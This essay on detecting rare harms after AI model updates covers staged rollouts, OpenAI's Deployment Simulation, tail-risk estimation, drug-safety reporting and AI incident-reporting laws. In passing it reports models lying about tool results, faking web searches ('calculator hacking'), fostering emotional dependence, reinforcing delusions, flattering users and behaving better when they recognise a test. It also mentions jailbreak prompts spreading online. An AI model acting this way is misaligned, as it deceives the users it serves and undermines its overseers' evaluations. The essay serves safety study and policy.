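A harm with no background rate, meaning it never happens without the update, is much easier to detect because one confirmed case is strong evidence. If the update causes one case per million conversations, three million conversations give a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The same rollout reaches that point in three days instead of 24. The stray Thai characters in Claude's English answers had a background rate close to zero. But if the first case could be an attack that kills thousands of people, the company has to look for precursors instead.

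### What a staged rollout buys

A staged rollout gives an update to a small share of users first and widens the share in steps, but it does not reduce the number of cases needed to detect a harm. If the company in the example released its update to everyone at once, the new version would reach 23.5 million conversations in about six hours, and the same 24 excess cases would have happened by then.

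Releasing an update to a small share of users first limits the harm done before anyone learns of it. Suppose news of each death takes 30 days to reach the company. With everyone on the new version, the doubling causes 100 excess deaths a day, or about 3,000 before the first report arrives. With 1% of users on it, there are about 30. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o reached everyone within two days, which is long enough to notice strange answers but not to hear from coroners or bereaved families.

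A slow rollout also prolongs harm when the update is an improvement. If a new version would cut a harm from two per million to one, keeping it at 1% of users leaves 99 avoidable cases a day among everyone else. A company that updates its model every two or three weeks will also often replace a version before a 24-day comparison is finished. It could pool several versions in one comparison, but then it could not tell which version caused the harm.

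The early users also have to resemble the later ones. OpenAI began a phased release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). The model was OpenAI's first to cross the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity ability, and OpenAI released it only to businesses at first so that they could fix their vulnerabilities. This makes sense as a defence against hacking, but a month without incident among businesses would be weak evidence of how the model treats a lonely fifteen-year-old. The sample-size formula works only if the two groups are alike apart from the update, which usually requires choosing users at random, for example by keeping a random holdback group on the old version.

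Even a large random comparison can mislead if it measures the wrong thing. OpenAI drew the wrong conclusion from the A/B test of GPT-4o because the test measured what users liked, and a larger sample would have made OpenAI more confident in the same conclusion.

### Replaying old conversations

A company can also estimate how a new model will behave in ordinary use without giving it to anybody. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), published in June, introduced a method called Deployment Simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe its five steps:

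1. Staff take a random sample of recent user messages from conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. The candidate model writes the next answer.
3. An automated audit searches these answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Staff add any new kinds to their list, settle the instructions for an AI grader for each one, and count how often each behaviour occurs. That frequency is the forecast.
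5. After release, they run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

Suppose a user has spent an hour telling GPT-5.2 that their neighbours are spying on them. Staff remove GPT-5.2's latest answer and have GPT-5.4 write a replacement, which the user never sees. A grader then checks whether the replacement encourages the suspicion.

Models can often tell when they are in a safety test and may behave better as a result. The method avoids this problem. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled nearly all the traditional tests as tests. It gave that label to 5.4% of real conversations and, according to OpenAI, to a similar share of simulated ones (5.1%).

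OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026. It used only ChatGPT conversations from people who let the company use their data to improve models, and it removed identifying information. It left out Temporary Chats, where some people may discuss what worries them most.

The researchers forecast the rates of 20 undesirable behaviours for GPT-5.4 and publicly registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They improved the simulation and registered their final forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

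Across all these models, the median error was a factor of 1.5. If a behaviour really occurs 10 times per 100,000 answers, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. OpenAI says the worst errors can be roughly ten times larger, and the paper includes a 21-fold error. Some results for GPT-5.4 appear below, as rates per 100,000 answers.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
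|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm or suicide | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Reinforcing delusions, mania or paranoia | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first two forecasts are impressive. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools three times as often as GPT-5.2, and it did. But the simulation also predicted a slight fall in emotional dependence, and the rate rose two and a half times. Its forecast for delusions was also in the wrong direction. These errors are worrying because a company relying on the simulation alone would have expected improvement in two of the behaviours most relevant to suicide and psychosis.

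Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with a cruder forecast, which assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviours and had no overall advantage. But it was more accurate for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5. Those behaviours are the important ones for deciding on a release, although nobody can know in advance which they will be. Across all the models, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of changes that large 84% of the time.

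To find the source of the large errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. A faithful simulation should reproduce the real rates, but this one often did not. They concluded that most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the live product, and that with a perfect simulation the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. They suspect the main cause was a different process for generating answers, which they say they have since fixed. If they are right, later forecasts should be considerably more accurate.

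Step 3 is the most relevant to harms that nobody has thought of. GPT-5.1 had started using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something, which OpenAI named calculator hacking. The automated audit detected this when the researchers replayed conversations with GPT-5.1, so it would have found the behaviour before release if OpenAI had been using the audit then. Calculator hacking was the only new kind of misalignment that OpenAI knew of in the ChatGPT conversations it studied. Detecting one fairly common behaviour is encouraging, but it does not establish that the audit would find a rare one.

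OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a product that answers a billion messages a day could give 5,000 bad answers a day. A new behaviour has to be more common than that to be discovered, because the audit needs several examples of it. Williams and colleagues assumed that the audit would detect anything that appeared at least ten times. With about 700,000 conversations, they could then be confident of finding only behaviours more common than about one in 35,000.

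Replaying more conversations would lower both limits, but slowly. For a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations, a company would need to replay 30 million to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. OpenAI says the method complements, but does not replace, tests that use deliberately difficult or hostile prompts.

Agents are harder to simulate because their answers depend on what their tools return. A company can't run an unreleased agent on live systems to see whether it deletes things. OpenAI used another model to simulate the tools' responses and tested this on 120,000 coding sessions by its own employees. At first, a model comparing real and simulated sessions picked the simulated one as the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce, after OpenAI gave the simulator the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past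 tool responses and read-only access to network services.

Nubank, a digital bank, uses a simpler method to test its customer service agents. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the bank simulates conversations, replacing any tool that could change something with a stand-in that returns made-up data. The bank can run 100 of these conversations in under ten minutes, and they have caught failed tool calls and a faulty server setting. But 100 runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 3%. The stand-ins also leave side effects untested, and these would often be an agent's most damaging mistakes.

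### Estimating what the test was too small to show

The methods described so far count bad answers, so they need at least one. Two newer methods use a model's randomness to get more information from each question. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so a question that got a safe answer once might get a harmful one on the thousandth attempt.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that the model's answer shows some unwanted behaviour. This probability is tiny for most queries, and much of the danger comes from the few where it is highest. As the number of queries grows, so does the chance that one of them is much more dangerous than any in the test. The paper forecasts how quickly this chance rises.

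They first convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to estimate the size of floods worse than any on record, suggests that high scores should become rarer in a regular way:

ln P(score > ψ) = aψ + b

Here a is a negative number, and the researchers estimate a and b by fitting a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test. To find the score that only one query in n exceeds, they set the probability on the left to 1/n and solve:

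ψₙ = −(ln n + b)/a, which converts back to pₙ = exp(−exp(−ψₙ))

Under the Gumbel-tail method, named after the probability distribution that behaves this way, the logarithm of the worst probability shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁴, and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk from 4 to 3, a factor of three quarters. If the pattern continues, it will be 2.25 at 10,000 queries, 1.69 at 100,000 and 1.27 at a million. The worst of a million queries would then produce the behaviour about 5% of the time, although no query in the test did so more than 0.1% of the time.

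Jones and colleagues tested this on several Claude models, mainly with requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their test sizes, 72% were that close, and some of the others were off by far more. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. The method also worked on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist being shut down.

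An estimate within a factor of ten is useful when the alternative is no estimate. But most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because that takes little compute, although a model can phrase dangerous instructions in many ways. In a smaller experiment with actual answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, 75% of the forecasts were right about whether the worst query would produce the behaviour more than half the time. The researchers checked their forecasts on at most 500,000 queries. They expect the method to extend to billions, but a line fitted to ten points could be badly wrong at that scale.

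Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, address the effort needed to measure these probabilities properly. They asked five small, openly available models 313 harmful questions without trying to trick them. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each question once, using the most likely words, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When they sampled 10,000 answers per question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. A test with one answer per question would have made this model look far safer than it is when asked repeatedly.

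Sampling 10,000 answers to every question takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues make an unsafe copy of the model by altering its internal activity. The copy gives harmful answers much more often. They correct for the higher rate with importance sampling, which weights each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it, compared with the copy. Suppose the copy gives a certain harmful answer 10% of the time and is 10,000 times as likely to give it as the original. In 500 attempts, the copy gives that answer about 50 times. Each counts as one ten-thousandth of a case, so the original's estimated rate is one in 100,000.

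The method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. Some of its estimates are as low as a few in a trillion, but the researchers checked the method against 10,000 ordinary answers per question, which is too few to confirm figures that small. The method also needs access to the model's internals, which the company has but outside testers usually don't, and it still needs an AI judge to recognise harmful answers.

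Their most troubling finding was that rewording a question can greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. They had another model reword each question 25 times without trying to make a harmful answer more likely. The model Phi-4 had an estimated probability of about one in a million of answering harmfully when asked for "the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes", but a 19% probability when asked how such beliefs could be "most potently spread". A company that tests one phrasing of a dangerous question may therefore learn very little about the others.

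### What each method assumes about future users

All of these estimates apply to people who use the model in roughly the way the test expected.

| Method | Assumption about future users |
|---|---|
| Rule of three | Their conversations are like those in the test, in the same proportions |
| Staged rollout | They are like the users who got the update first, and will use it in the same way |
| Deployment Simulation | They will send the new model the kinds of message they sent the old one |
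| Jones and colleagues' forecasts | Their queries come from the same mix as the test queries, and the most dangerous ones continue the same curve |
| Angell and colleagues' estimates | None for a single fixed question; forecasts for new questions need a representative set of test questions |

For ordinary use, the assumption need not hold exactly. Williams and colleagues repeated their simulation with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 with much older versions of ChatGPT. The average error was a factor of 2.44, up from 1.75 with recent conversations. This suggests that people's habits change slowly enough for old conversations to be informative, and that outside researchers could make rough forecasts without a company's private data.

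The assumption is much weaker for deliberate misuse. An attacker tries one wording after another and keeps what works, so attempts are not independent draws from a fixed mix. If somebody finds a prompt that gets past the model's refusals and posts it online, thousands of people may use it the next day. Jones and colleagues did not study this kind of change, but they note that adversaries may adapt to the model. New abilities cause a similar problem, because people rarely ask an old model to do something it can't do. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations to find rarer failures, but acknowledge that this would fail if the old messages don't draw out the new risk.

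An update can also change how people use the model. A more flattering model may keep people talking for longer and lead them to confide more, and after a few weeks some of them will be having conversations that nobody had with the earlier version. Deployment Simulation replaces only the latest answer, so everything before it still comes from a conversation with the older, less flattering model. The researchers tried simulating several turns and saw no meaningful improvement, but a dependency or a delusion can develop over months, much longer than a few extra turns cover.

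## Who reports suspected harm, and what must a report contain?

Once an update is in use, somebody has to notice a harm and tell an organisation that can act on it. Drug regulators get many of their first warnings from spontaneous reports, which are unsolicited reports of suspected harm from patients, families and professionals.

### How a report about a medicine travels

In Britain, anyone who suspects a side effect can fill in a Yellow Card and send it to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). The scheme was originally for doctors and dentists, but later opened to pharmacists, nurses and, since 2005, patients. Reporters don't need proof. The agency asks for reports of every suspected reaction to a new medicine, however minor, but mainly of serious reactions to older medicines. For vaccines and other biological products, it also asks for the brand and batch number,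 because batches can differ.

The United States has separate reporting systems for drugs and vaccines. Reports about drugs go to the FDA through its MedWatch programme and into a database long known as the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS). Reports about vaccines go to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which the FDA runs with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Doctors report drug reactions voluntarily, but manufacturers must by law pass on the reports they receive. If a reaction is serious and the label does not already mention it, the manufacturer must tell the FDA within 15 days.

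A valid report has four elements: an identifiable reporter, an identifiable patient, a suspected medicine and a suspected reaction. The patient need not be named, and an age or initials may be enough. These elements are meant to establish that a real person was harmed and that somebody can answer questions about it. A message that "people are dying from this pill" is not a valid report, but a company that receives such a message should try to get the missing details.

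Staff then remove duplicates, since a doctor, a hospital and a relative may all report the same death. They code each reaction in a standard vocabulary, so that "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" count as the same reaction, and use statistical tests to find unusual patterns. Medical reviewers read the reports behind a pattern and check whether the timing makes sense, whether the symptoms eased when the patient stopped the drug, and what else could explain them. The MHRA can also consult an independent panel, the Commission on Human Medicines. The result may be a new warning, a limit on who can take the drug, a further study or a withdrawal.

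### Most cases never reach the system

In *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006), Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. These studies found cases without relying on reports, such as by searching medical records, and then estimated how many had reached a reporting system. The median rate of under-reporting was 94%, and half of the studies had rates between 82% and 98%. Doctors were somewhat better at reporting serious reactions already linked to a particular drug, but the median under-reporting rate for those was still 85%.

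If 6% of cases are reported, a company that needs reports of 24 excess cases to detect a doubling would not detect it until about 400 excess cases had happened. At a reporting rate of 15%, that number falls to about 160.

The share of harms that people report can also change. Suppose 40 users a week die by suicide within a day of using a chatbot, and an update raises this to 80. At a 6% reporting rate, reports rise from about 2.4 a week to 4.8. But a television documentary that doubled the reporting rate would produce the same rise with no extra deaths.

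### RotaShield, 1998 to 1999

Despite these weaknesses, spontaneous reports have revealed harms that trials were too small to detect. RotaShield is one of the best examples, and the numbers in that case are unusually well documented.

On 31 August 1998, the FDA licensed RotaShield, a vaccine that protected infants against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. In the trials, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants and 1 of 4,633 infants given a placebo had developed intussusception, a condition in which one part of the bowel slides into another and blocks it. Even if the vaccine had no effect, chance alone would put at least five of the six cases in the larger, vaccinated group about 39% of the time. The manufacturer listed intussusception on the label as a possible reaction, and the CDC's vaccine advisers asked for monitoring after release.

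By 7 July 1999, VAERS had received 15 reports of intussusception in vaccinated infants, which the CDC described that month in its *Morbidity and Mortality Weekly Report*. Doctors had given about 1.5 million doses by the start of June, and the CDC expected 14 to 16 cases within a week of a dose by coincidence, based on the background rate. VAERS had reports of only 11 such cases among infants vaccinated by then, so the reports, taken at face value, gave no sign that the vaccine caused harm.

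The CDC still had good reasons to worry. VAERS receives reports of only some cases, so 11 reports could easily mean far more than 16 cases. The pattern was also hard to explain by coincidence, since 13 of the 15 infants had fallen ill after their first dose, and 12 within a week of a dose. Early figures from a Californian health plan and from Minnesota also suggested a link, though they included few cases. In mid-July the CDC recommended that doctors suspend use of the vaccine while it investigated.

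The investigation was a case-control study, published by Trudy Murphy and colleagues as *Intussusception among Infants Given an Oral Rotavirus Vaccine* (2001). They compared 429 infants who had had intussusception with 1,763 similar infants who had not, across 19 states, and checked when each had been vaccinated. The odds of intussusception were about 22 times higher 3 to 14 days after the first dose. The researchers estimated that the vaccine would cause one extra case for every 4,670 to 9,474 infants vaccinated. The manufacturer withdrew RotaShield in October 1999, before the study was published and less than 14 months after the vaccine was licensed.

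At a risk of one in 10,000, the trials should have produced about one extra case among the vaccinated infants, too few to distinguish from chance. Regulators therefore wanted much larger trials of the next rotavirus vaccines. The makers of RotaTeq and Rotarix each enrolled more than 60,000 infants, over four times as many as in the RotaShield trials, and found no increase in intussusception. Later monitoring found a small risk that these trials had missed, which the CDC puts at between one in 20,000 and one in 100,000 infants in the United States.

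The reports were useful for several reasons. Intussusception is a sudden illness with a definite diagnosis, and it usually puts an infant in hospital. The doctor knew the child had been vaccinated, and the date was in the medical records. When reports arrived, the CDC knew roughly how many doses doctors had given and how common the illness normally was. For a psychosis that develops over two months of nightly conversations with a chatbot, an investigator might have none of this information.

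### What exists for AI

The thumbs-down button is the most familiar way to report a bad answer. It may work for a wrong fact or broken code, but it is poorly suited to rare severe harm. Users press it just after reading an answer, before any outcome is known, and only if they recognise that the answer was bad. If a chatbot confirms a user's delusion, the user may well press thumbs-up. The company can then mistake harmful answers for successful ones, as the GPT-4o episode showed.

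A support ticket leaves room for an explanation, but support staff usually try to resolve one customer's problem at a time. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar weakness in the complaint database of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The bureau passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which has to respond. As far as the researchers know, the complaints taken together have not led to any enforcement or new law, even though academics have found troubling trends in them. By contrast, officials use VAERS to look for side effects that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine.

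Outside the companies, the main records are public incident databases. The AI Incident Database publishes incidents that people submit, and the OECD's (an organisation of mostly rich countries) AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor collects news stories automatically. Both cover all kinds of AI, and Dai and colleagues note that most entries are news events rather than descriptions of how a particular model behaved. The databases also reflect biases in press coverage. According to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), they contain too many sudden, dramatic events reported in English and too few slow or diffuse ones.

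Mengesha and colleagues searched both databases for American cases in which a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. The OECD monitor had 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general stories about chatbots, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

The AI Incident Database had the opposite problem. Its matches rose from 2 to 12, but the estimated number of harms rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of the increase in estimated harms came from two entries, one about an OpenAI statement on how many users show signs of suicidal thinking and one about chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm. A count of entries can therefore be far above or far below the number of harms, and neither database would show whether one version of a model was worse than the last.

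Social media has sometimes worked better. Users' posts helped alert OpenAI to the flattery in April 2025, and Dai and colleagues suggest that likes and reposts on Twitter acted as a crude tally of complaints. Flattery suited this because it affected nearly everyone and the screenshots were funny. At about the same time, people on Reddit were describing partners and relatives who had developed spiritual delusions while using ChatGPT. Many of these cases had begun weeks before the update, and they came across as separate personal stories. The researchers speculate that this is one reason they led to less decisive action, although the problem was also harder to fix.

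### Aggregated individual reporting

Dai and colleagues propose a system closer to VAERS, called aggregated individual reporting. People affected by a particular AI system would report specific experiences with it. An administrator would decide in advance what kind of pattern should lead to action, then combine the reports over time. In their ChatGPT example, reports would contain a transcript and the user's notes, and a pattern of dangerous flattery in the newest model could lead to a rollback.

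As far as they know, no public system of this kind is in mainstream use for AI. They do describe a smaller, related effort in which a hospital system collected clinicians' comments on an AI tool that writes up medical appointments, and grouped the comments to find errors that could affect patients.

A reporting system's strengths and weaknesses depend largely on who runs it. The AI company knows exactly when it released each update, can look for more evidence in its own records, and can fix the fault, but it can also quietly ignore the reports. A government agency or charity is less likely to ignore them, but it knows almost nothing beyond what reporters tell it and cannot change the model. Charities also run out of money. Dai and colleagues give examples of outside monitoring projects that have disappeared.

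Medicine partly avoids this choice. A patient can report to the manufacturer or the regulator, and the manufacturer has to pass serious cases on to the regulator. AI reporting could work the same way, with the company adding the technical details and the regulator keeping its own copy. The company could still fail to act on a report, but the regulator would also know about it.

The approach has weaknesses that more reports won't fix. People may report in bad faith or copy complaints they have seen online, and different groups report at different rates. Dai and colleagues accept these objections but think only a working system will show how serious they are. This is reasonable, since nobody has measured under-reporting for chatbots. The 94% figure comes from a field with doctors, established forms and decades of practice, so it may be optimistic for chatbots, which have none of these.

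### When the user cannot report

Reports of the most serious harms to users have to come from other people, because a user who has died cannot report and a user who is deluded probably sees no reason to.

Family and friends are the most likely to notice a change. Dai and colleagues include users' loved ones among those who could report, and one of their examples is a person whose partner has been called a "chosen one" by a chatbot for two weeks. But relatives may not know that the person was using a chatbot, and after a death they may be unable to open the account. If they go to a lawyer instead of the company, the company may not hear of the case for months. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI four months after he died.

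Doctors and therapists who see patients after a breakdown or a suicide attempt could ask about chatbot use, as they already ask about drugs and alcohol. Coroners and medical examiners, who investigate sudden deaths, may have access to the person's phone. Either group could report more consistently than grieving relatives, but they would need a reason to think the information mattered and somewhere to send it, since a coroner who sees one such death a year will not find a pattern alone.

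An AI agent may harm someone other than its user. If an agent deletes a supplier's records, the supplier may be the first to notice but not know that an AI was involved. Businesses that run agents would need to be able to report on behalf of whoever was harmed and attach the agent's record of its actions.

These outsiders often know what happened to the person but not what the chatbot wrote, while the company often knows only what the chatbot wrote. A report is valuable largely because it connects the two.

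### A usable report form

The four elements of a valid drug report adapt easily to AI: a reporter, a person or organisation harmed, an AI product and a suspected harm. A report with only these elements should be accepted as valid, because a form that required much more would discourage people from reporting. But finding out whether an update caused the harm requires more detail.

| Field | What the reporter enters | Use |
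|---|---|---|
| Reporter | Contact details and relationship to the user | Follow-up questions and removal of duplicates |
| Person harmed | Age group, sex and country | Finding harms confined to one group |
| Product and version | Product, model name if known, and the account or conversation identifier | Looking up exactly what was running |
| Dates | First worrying conversation, last conversation and the harm itself | Comparison with the dates of updates |
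| Settings | Whether memory was on; any custom instructions, chosen personality or connected tools | Reconstructing what the model was given |
| Conversation | A link or copy, including earlier conversations if the harm built up | Checking what the model wrote |
| Outcome | What happened, how serious it was and who confirmed it | Separating a death or hospital stay from a fright |
| Other explanations | Illness, medicines, recent losses and other chatbots | Judging whether the product contributed |

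The model version is the hardest field for reporters to fill in. A vaccine vial has a batch number on it, but a chatbot user sees at most a model name, and OpenAI kept the same name through every update to GPT-4o. During a staged rollout, two people using the same named model on the same afternoon may have different versions. Reporters can't be expected to know which version they had, but if they give the time and the account they used, the company can look it up, provided it has recorded which version answered each message.

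Whether memory was on matters because many chatbots can carry information from one conversation into the next. A bizarre answer may depend on something the user wrote weeks earlier, and an engineer who enters the same question into a fresh account may get a sensible reply. If memory was off, the conversation contains more of what the engineer needs to reproduce the answer.

Dai and colleagues give a case where the age and sex of the people harmed were important. Doctors noticed myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, in people who had received COVID-19 vaccines, and at first the problem appeared to be general. Later analysis of VAERS reports and other data showed that the increased risk was mainly in younger men. The researchers argue that breaking down the reports by group from the beginning would have revealed this sooner. An AI model update could likewise be harmless to most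 adults but dangerous to fourteen-year-olds.

Suppose a woman reports that her 34-year-old brother was admitted to a psychiatric ward on 4 April. He had used a chatbot for a year without trouble, but from about 20 March he talked to it most of the night, with memory on, and told his family that it had chosen him for a mission. She attaches two conversations and mentions that he had recently lost his job. The company finds that his account moved to a new version on 11 March. This does not show that the update made him ill, because losing his job and sleeping badly could both have contributed. But the company could compare her report with others that give the same kinds of detail, which it could not do with posts that say only that "the chatbot has gone weird".

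These transcripts are extremely private, and the brother may not want his sister or an engineer to read them, so the form should allow a report without the conversation. The company could keep its own copy for a fixed period while it seeks permission, so that the evidence isn't lost to routine deletion.

### Why a count needs a denominator

Even with perfect report forms, the number of reports can double without the model becoming more dangerous. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count depends on how readily people report, how much they use the system, and how often use leads to harm. An update that attracts new users can increase the number of reports even if it makes each conversation safer.

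Mengesha and colleagues illustrate this with an estimate for American users. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It had also published information on how often different models responded badly in difficult conversations of this kind. They combined these figures with estimates of how many Americans used any chatbot, and assumed that other companies' products were similar.

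| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Conversations in which the chatbot answered badly | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Share answered badly | 60% | 33% | Fell by almost half |

Chatbots had become safer per conversation, though someone looking only at the middle row would conclude the opposite. But more people received bad answers in 2025, so a public health official has reason to care about the total, while an engineer deciding whether an update made the model worse needs the rate.

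The absolute numbers are not very reliable, because OpenAI measured bad answers on conversations it had chosen for being challenging. The true share in ordinary conversations may be much lower. The researchers were also cautious about the trend. When they allowed for errors of up to a factor of two in the harm estimates and 1.5 in the exposure estimates, they gave a weight of only 59% to the combination of growing use and falling risk, 32% to "unclassifiable", and 10% to both getting worse.

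A more basic limitation for detecting a bad update is that the method compares one period with another, so it misses a harm that rises and falls within a single period. In this example, the researchers applied the same 60% failure rate to every month from January 2024 to July 2025. The flattering GPT-4o update was released and withdrawn during that period, so the method would have missed even a large effect on suicidal users.

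A company can interpret harm reports much better than an outside body can, because it can count the conversations each version handles. Suppose an old version has 20 reports from 200 million conversations and a new one has 30 from 600 million. The number of reports has risen by half, but the rate has fallen from 10 per 100 million conversations to 5. An outside body with only the reports would probably investigate the wrong version. A duty to report harms would therefore be much more useful if companies also had to disclose how many conversations each version handled.

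### What the law requires in December 2026

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommended adverse event reporting for AI in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, on the grounds that even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every serious harm. They thought existing regulators might handle many of the problems that reports uncovered. California then passed a law with a narrow reporting duty.

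The law, SB 53, applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Under the text in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), these developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event qualify:

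- somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the internal numbers that determine its behaviour), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm;
- loss of control of a model causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

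A catastrophic risk means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion of property damage, from "a single incident". The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder or theft.

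New York's RAISE Act uses the same definitions. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), shortens the ordinary deadline to 72 hours after a developer determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe so. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal summary *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists maximum fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

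Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that also takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Its definitions closely match those in the other two states' laws, but it also requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Developers will have to report to the state's emergency agency and attorney general within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the danger is imminent, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats.

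The European Union defines harm more broadly. Under its AI Act, an incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to a person's death or serious harm to their health, even if only one person is harmed. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report such incidents to the EU's AI Office. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets reporting deadlines for each type of harm. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it.

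| Law or code | In force | Main triggers | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | The same four | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Closely modelled on the same four | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent |
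| EU, AI Act and code of practice | August 2025 | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disrupted infrastructure, serious security breaches and some violations of rights | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for security breaches, 10 for a death, 15 for most other harms |

### Would a doubled death rate be reportable?

If an update raises suicides among a chatbot's users from 40 a week to 80, it causes 80 extra deaths within two weeks. That is more than 50, but the company would probably still have no duty to report them in California.

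The deaths happened separately, to unconnected people, so they do not look like "a single incident". Although a lawyer could argue that the update itself was the incident, the model would still have to have done one of the things on the list. Encouraging a despairing user is not help with a weapon or an escape from control, and it does not obviously amount to murder. The best remaining argument is that a model which behaves so differently from what its developer intended is a "loss of control". SB 53 does not define that phrase, though most people would take it to mean something more dramatic than a badly trained chatbot. The 24-hour rule would not apply either, because it covers only events that are already critical safety incidents.

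New York's definitions lead to the same answer, and Illinois's probably do too. If a drug's label did not mention suicide, a manufacturer in the same position would have to send the FDA each report of a death suspected to be caused by the drug within 15 days, even if it had not established that the drug was responsible.

In the EU, even one of these deaths could be reportable, and under the code a company has 10 days to report it after learning that its model was involved. But the company may not know which deaths to report. About half of the 80 people who die each week would have died without the update, and there may be no way to tell them from the others. A company that sees only the higher total knows that something is wrong but may be unable to identify anyone its model harmed. The code calls for companies to include related patterns from their monitoring when they report an incident,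 but it is less clear that a pattern without an identified case would start the 10-day period.

California also lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, so a bereaved parent could write to the Office of Emergency Services. The parent would have to explain why the death qualifies as a critical safety incident, and it probably doesn't. The office must review developers' reports but doesn't have to review those from the public. A report must include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model. It need not include the model version or the exposure. The reports are exempt from public records requests, but the office will publish anonymised summaries each year, with the first due on 1 January 2027, under *Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

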